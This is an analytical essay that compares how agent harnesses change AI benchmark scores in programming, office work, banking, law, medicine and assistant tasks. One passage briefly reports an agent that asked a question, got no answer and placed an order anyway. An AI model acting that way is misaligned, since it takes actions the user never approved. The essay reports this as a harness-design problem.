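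The eight ratings combine into an index from 0 to 100. Computing occupations have the highest group average, at 56.1, but office and administrative jobs are close behind at 53.2. Payroll clerks (75.2) and tax preparers (70.9) score well above the computing average. If the index is right, programming has only a small advantage over much clerical work.

A language model produced the ratings, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared them with actual automation. Two other models ranked the occupations almost identically, but all three could share the same mistakes. The index also doesn't account for how many hours people spend on each listed task. It concerns training methods that might be available within five years, so it is less useful for judging what a harness can check today.

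### When code passes its tests but isn't good enough

Programming has less of an advantage than it seems if tests are a poor guide to good software. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem.

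The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had actually merged, so METR counted the human acceptance rate of 68% as a full score. On that scale, the AI patches' acceptance rate was 24 points below their pass rate on the tests. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points.

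The study probably overstates the problem for a good current harness. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, all the patches came from one harness, and the agents couldn't respond to reviews. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

The tests were much better at rejecting bad patches than at confirming good ones. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but only among tasks that its model often failed. A harness can therefore use failed tests as a fairly reliable reason to keep working, but shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the work is finished.

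Gorinova and colleagues describe slower signals that could cover some of the difference. Tests give results within minutes and reviews within hours, while reverted changes or failures in use may take days or weeks to appear. Their system, NS2, has strict style rules, limits on how parts of the code may depend on one another, and daily reviews by other agents. If reviewers keep making the same complaint, the builders can turn it into a rule that the harness checks every time. Accountants and lawyers could do the same with their review comments, although a rule about missing invoices is much easier to automate than one about poor advice.

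### Coding's lead also comes from training

Laboratories train models heavily on code, partly for the reasons Karpathy and Wei give. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains that reinforcement learning gives a model problems to solve instead of text to imitate. For code, public projects can supply the problems, containers can run each attempt, and tests can score it. The same features that help a harness also help a laboratory train the model, so one can't tell from the success of coding agents how much the harness and the training each contributed.

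In tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly doubled one model's score in the same harness. Switching from one working harness to another has rarely raised a score as much.

The model in a coding harness has probably had much more practice at fixing code than at reconciling ledgers. The harness might help an accountant less than it helps a programmer, because the model doesn't know accounting as well, or it might help more, because the model still makes simple mistakes that instructions and checks could prevent.

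## Do harness changes help in other occupations?

Some harness changes help in other occupations too. As in programming, the largest gains came from fixing a harness that kept the model from finishing its work. Among harnesses that already worked, scores on spreadsheets, office documents and professional assignments were usually close. Assistant tasks are the main exception. On one set of everyday personal jobs, the best and worst of five harnesses typically scored about 8 points apart.

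The table lists comparisons in which the model stayed the same. Xu, Liu and Han, and Lee and colleagues tested other kinds of work alongside code. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested assistants on general questions and everyday tasks. "49-line" is the harness Xu's searches started from, and "evolved" is the version they ended with. All the scores come from benchmarks rather than real workplaces.

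| Work and number of tasks | Model | Harnesses | Scores | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets, 400 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code; mini-SWE-agent; OpenCode | 88.4%; 87.9%; 88.4% | Gaps above 2 points excluded | Liu and Han |
| Analysing financial data, 150 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code; mini-SWE-agent; OpenCode | 74.3%; 74.0%; 73.3% | Gaps up to about 5 points possible | Liu and Han |
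| Questions on Treasury documents, 73 | GLM-5.3 | 49-line; Claude Code; evolved | 58.2%; 63.2%; 65.1% | No interval given | Xu |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49-line; Codex; evolved | 66.4%; 63.7%; 65.3% | No interval given | Xu |
| Serving bank customers, 37 | GLM-5.3 | 49-line; Claude Code; evolved | 46.0%; 59.0%; 56.8% | No interval given | Xu |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49-line; Codex; evolved | 51.4%; 46.0%; 52.3% | No interval given | Xu |
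| Web research, 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49-line; Codex; evolved | 34%; 93%; 90% | Far beyond chance | Xu |
| Banking, consulting and law, 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49-line; Codex; evolved | 49.6; 51.4; 50.2 (average score) | No interval given | Xu |
| Tasks with images or video, 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Evolved → tuned further | Up 10.4 points | 0.8 to 20.3 | Xu |
| Same | GLM-5.3-Flash | Evolved → tuned further | Up 17.0 points | 7.7 to 27.2 | Xu |
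| Naming the criminal charge | GPT-OSS-120B | Best earlier → evolved | 29% → 45% | No interval given | Lee and colleagues |
| Naming the disease | GPT-OSS-120B | Best earlier → evolved | 83.0% → 86.8% | No interval given | Lee and colleagues |
| Harder assistant questions, 86 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Single loop → planner, worker and reviewer | 56% → 84% | Half as large if runs with a provider fault count as failures | Starace |
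| Everyday personal tasks, 100 | 18 models | Five harnesses | Median gap 8.3 points | Chance alone would give about 2.6 | Koc and colleagues |

### Spreadsheets and data analysis

For the spreadsheet test, a program compared each of the agent's workbooks with a reference copy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted all 400 tasks twice in each harness, and the six scores fell between 87.0% and 88.8%. Liu and Han could set a tighter limit here than for most models on bug fixes because the results were steadier. A rerun changed 4 to 6% of the outcomes, and switching harnesses changed about 5%.

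The data-analysis questions come from DABstep, a benchmark built on a set of financial files. Claude Code ranked first of the three harnesses in the first run, with 111 right answers out of 150. In the second run it got 112 right but ranked last, because the other two harnesses each got six more right than before.

Both tests suit a coding agent. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, so the model must have edited the workbooks through commands, and it did as well that way as with Claude Code's larger set of tools. But all three harnesses are coding products. A harness that included a company's bookkeeping rules and checked whether the accounts balanced might do better. Liu and Han also used only one model here, and the best harness for bug fixes depended on the model.

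### Office documents and customer service

In OfficeQA Pro, the agent finds figures in nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins and calculates with them. GLM-5.3 gained 6.8 points in the harness it evolved, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost about a point. Sol had little to gain from better handling of long outputs, because the 49-line harness exceeded the model's input limit on only 1% of these tasks.

Xu found that the questions behind Sol's lower scores were ambiguous, for example about whether to use the fiscal or calendar year. The same wrong answers appeared in Codex and in other runs of the 49-line harness. An office worker would ask a colleague which year was meant, but an agent taking the benchmark can't ask anyone.

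One of Sol's evolved harnesses had the model review its answer in a fresh conversation, with only the task and the files. On one question, Sol first calculated 42,587 million euros. During the review, it found that a later bulletin had revised the figures, and it corrected the answer to 44,174 million. But the harness ran this review on every document question and still scored 63.0%, below the 49-line harness's 66.4%, so such corrections must have been too rare to outweigh other losses and chance.

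In τ³-Bench, the banking test, the agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow the bank's rules. GLM-5.3 gained 10.8 points in its evolved harness and 13.1 in Claude Code. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash lost 4.1 and 8.1 points with the same two changes. These figures are rough because there were only 37 tasks, each run twice. Xu's 95% interval for another comparison on the same tasks extends about 10 points on either side, and even GLM-5.3's gains are only slightly larger than that.

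The run logs are more informative than the scores. In one conversation, a customer wanted to replace a credit card. GLM-5.3 twice wrote its answer as an ordinary reply without calling the tool that sends messages, so the customer would not have seen either one. The evolved harness sent each reply back and prompted the model to confirm that it had delivered the result. The model then used the tool, and the customer applied for the new card.

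A different rule did harm in one of Sol's harnesses, which, like GPT-5.6 Luna's, deleted the oldest messages when the history got long. It kept the task description, where a coding agent normally finds the request. But in the banking test the customer makes the request during the conversation, and the first cut deleted it in all 11 runs where the harness shortened the history. Only one of those runs passed, and seven continued until they hit the 200-step limit.

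On GAIA2, which simulates a phone whose apps keep receiving messages, Codex scored 10 points higher than the 49-line harness with GPT-5.6 Sol. The evolved harness showed no such gain. It took longer on each app call, so it fell behind on tasks with deadlines. GLM-5.3's evolved harness offered the apps to the model as tools without specifying what type of value each setting needed, so the model often wrote numbers as text and the calls failed. In the 49-line harness, the model wrote the requests itself on the command line and avoided this error.

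### Web research, professional work and images

Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 16.3. Of those 12.5 points, 11.2 came from BrowseComp-Plus alone.

The BrowseComp-Plus tasks are research questions about roughly 100,000 web pages stored as files. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters, and the 49-line harness put the entire output into the next prompt. The model's interface rejected prompts that long, which ended 65 of the 100 tasks. The evolved harness showed Sol only part of a long output. It then narrowed its searches, read the likely files one at a time, and answered 57 of those 65 questions correctly. Codex, which also cuts long outputs, scored 93%, so someone already using it would have gained nothing from the change.

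On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points and could have been chance. One of the four, *APEX-Agents* (2026), is the closest of Xu's tests to professional work. Its tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who based them on realistic projects with the files and software a person would use. Codex's average score was less than 2 points higher than the 49-line harness's. The gaps between harnesses on Agents' Last Exam were also modest.

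There are at least two possible reasons for the small gap on APEX-Agents. The model may lack the professional knowledge, which no general harness supplies. Or a harness could help, but only if someone who knew the work had designed it, which isn't true of Codex or the 49-line harness. Xu's test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later tuning helped much more with images. Xu continued the search on Claw-Eval, whose tasks include reading scans and finding scenes in videos. Sol's earlier harness had let the model look at the same images repeatedly, and the model delivered nothing before the ten-minute limit on 22 of the 34 test tasks with images or video. The new version capped the number of images and set a deadline for delivering work. GLM-5.3-Flash's harness could not show the model images. When asked to extract a clip of two boys chasing each other from a video, the model had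 tried to find the scene from changes in pixel brightness and from motion data. Once it could view frames, it delivered the clip in about three minutes.

Over all 100 Claw-Eval tasks, though, Sol gained only 2.5 points and GLM-5.3-Flash only 2.8, and both intervals include zero. The gains on the 34 visual tasks should have raised the overall scores by 3.5 and 5.8 points, so scores on the other 66 tasks must have fallen by an average of about 1.5 points for Sol and 4.5 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

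The last edit to Sol's harness also stopped Sol from doing a kind of work it could do before. The edit added a rule that a task ends once the agent has sent the user a message. In one of GAIA2's five categories, something changes after the first message and the agent has to keep working. Sol solved 8 of the 20 tasks in that category before the edit and none after it. The rule made sense for the job that prompted it, in which an agent had asked a question, got no answer and placed an order anyway. A harness for several occupations may need different rules for when to stop, and perhaps a way to identify the job.

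### Law and medicine

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler use of the harness. The model saw labelled examples one at a time, and the harness decided what to store and which examples to show with each new problem. The model then had to match a case description to one of 215 criminal charges, or a description of symptoms to one of 22 diseases.

On the criminal charges, the evolved harness scored 45%. The best earlier harness, ACE, scored 29%, as did a prompt containing the available examples. ACE keeps edited notes on what the model has learned. The search didn't use the test cases, so the 16-point gain doesn't come from tuning on them. The evolved harness also added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as ACE did, averaged over three sets of tasks. It did slightly worse than ACE on the third set, which concerned chemical reactions, scoring 14% to ACE's 16%.

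Lee and colleagues then tested the evolved harness on nine new text-classification datasets. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. But ACE did better on all three financial tasks: tagging figures in financial reports (74.0% to 67.0%), judging the tone of financial text (96.7% to 94.0%) and sorting bank customers' questions (83.3% to 82.7%). The last gap is too small to mean much. A company that handles financial documents would have reason to test both.

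These tasks leave out much of what prosecutors and doctors do. A prosecutor has to establish the facts, judge whether the evidence will hold up and decide whether to charge anyone. The benchmark's descriptions are written after someone has done most of that work, and the model still names the wrong charge more than half the time. A doctor has to question and examine the patient and order tests, and the patient's disease may not be one of the 22 listed. The results are good evidence that a harness can choose more useful past cases for a model to read, which a law firm or clinic could use in a research tool. But we can learn little from them about legal or medical judgement.

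### General assistants

GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. Starace compared a single loop with two designs that plan first. In one, the model takes turns as planner, worker and reviewer. In the other, it writes a plan and then carries it out in a new conversation. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and had five models attempt each question up to three times.

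The 28-point gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret because it excludes many runs that a fault in Anthropic's interface ended, mostly in the two planned designs. If those runs count as failures, the gain is 14 points, with an interval from 6 to 22. Neither figure is quite right, because counting the runs as failures attributes the provider's fault to the harness, while excluding them may remove some of the harder web questions.

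The other problem is that the designs had different tools. The single loop used a browser, while the planned designs had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about the same from both planned designs, so the improvement could have come from the planning, the tools or both. The two planned designs had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the design that plans once scored 86.0% on the harder questions and the design with a reviewer scored 75.2%. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across all three designs.

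Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs. A written plan may have partly replaced that reasoning, in which case the gains would be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on. Planning first had no clear advantage on the 16 questions that came with documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder questions in that set correctly in the single loop.

Koc and colleagues based their 100 tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with a folder of 188 files, some of them out of date. To pass, the agent has to meet every requirement for correctness and safety. Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, which came third of the five harnesses tested, with an average of 43.0%.

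Most of the 8.3-point median gap is probably real rather than due to chance, at least on these 100 tasks. Each pairing of model and harness made 900 attempts, three per task at each of three reasoning settings. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of these groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5%, so 33.4% had mixed results. Two of the three possible pairs in a mixed group disagree, so two attempts at the same task disagree about 22% of the time. The average of 900 attempts then has a standard deviation of √(0.22 ÷ 2 ÷ 900), or 1.1 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would finish about 2.6 points apart.

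Averaged over the 18 models, however, the five harnesses were within 2.5 points of one another. Larger differences came from particular pairings of model and harness, as they did on bug fixes. All five of OpenAI's models scored lowest in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 55.4% of attempts there and 62.4% to 65.3% in the other harnesses. MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed 19.6% in Codex and 35.4% in Claude Code. A person who chooses a model first should therefore check how it does in the harness they plan to use.

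Models still varied far more than harnesses, with a median gap of 47.9 points between models, but that figure depends on including weak models. Among the five strongest models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6. Someone who can afford any of those five might gain as much from changing the harness as from changing the model.

Part of the harness effect may come from how answers are written up. In one task, agents had to find a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, diet and travel time. They chose the right one in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times. Of the failures, 518 were solely for not naming the required files. Adding an instruction to the harness to list sources could therefore raise the pass rate a great deal without improving the choice of restaurant. That would help an accountant, who has to document each figure, but would hardly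 matter to someone booking dinner.

### Has programming been a typical case?

Xu's study allows the most direct comparison, because it ran the same models in the same harnesses on both coding and other work. The table below shows the average gains over the 49-line harness. "Coding" means Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and "other" means the document, banking and phone-app tests.

| Model | Claude Code or Codex, coding | Claude Code or Codex, other | Evolved harness, coding | Evolved harness, other |
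|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +4.3 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.7 | +0.6 | +12.7 | −0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +9.2 | −4.2 | +6.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.7 | +4.7 | −8.5 | −9.7 |
| Average | +9.0 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −1.5 |

Replacing the 49-line harness with a commercial one raised scores by 9.0 points on coding and 1.7 on the other work. In GPT-5.6 Sol's three separate searches, both coding scores rose every time, while the other three scores rose in some searches and fell in others. So far, harness changes seem to help more with programming than with other work. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since some of these tests have only a few dozen tasks and most of the coding gain comes from Terminal-Bench.

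How much a new harness helps may depend less on the occupation than on how often the old harness fails. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the 49-line harness overran the input limit on 65% of the web research tasks, 12% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 7% of the banking tasks and at most 2% of the document, phone-app and professional tasks. The largest gain by far was in web research, where that harness failed most often.

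The comparison is also unfair to the other occupations, because Claude Code and Codex began as tools for programmers. They have had years of work on coding, and Xu tested no harness that had received the same effort from people who know banking or law. In early trials, Xu ran four searches on the phone-app tasks alone. The resulting harnesses scored between 43% and 54% on new tasks, compared with 44% for the starting harness, an average gain of 4 points. Each search was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a harness designed for one kind of work can do better than a general one.

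Progress in other occupations may be slower because grading takes more human work. Xu's searches each used 300 graded attempts, and programs could do most of the grading. Sun and colleagues point out that two well-known tests of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, rely on human judgement. If an expert took half an hour over each result, grading 300 attempts would take 150 hours. Sun and colleagues avoided this by accepting only tasks with a checkable result. For instance, they would reject a request to design a role-playing game but accept one to reproduce an existing game exactly. Even their professional tasks therefore lean towards work that, like programming, is easy to check, and the 16 earlier benchmarks they reviewed had no tasks in 13 of their 55 fields.
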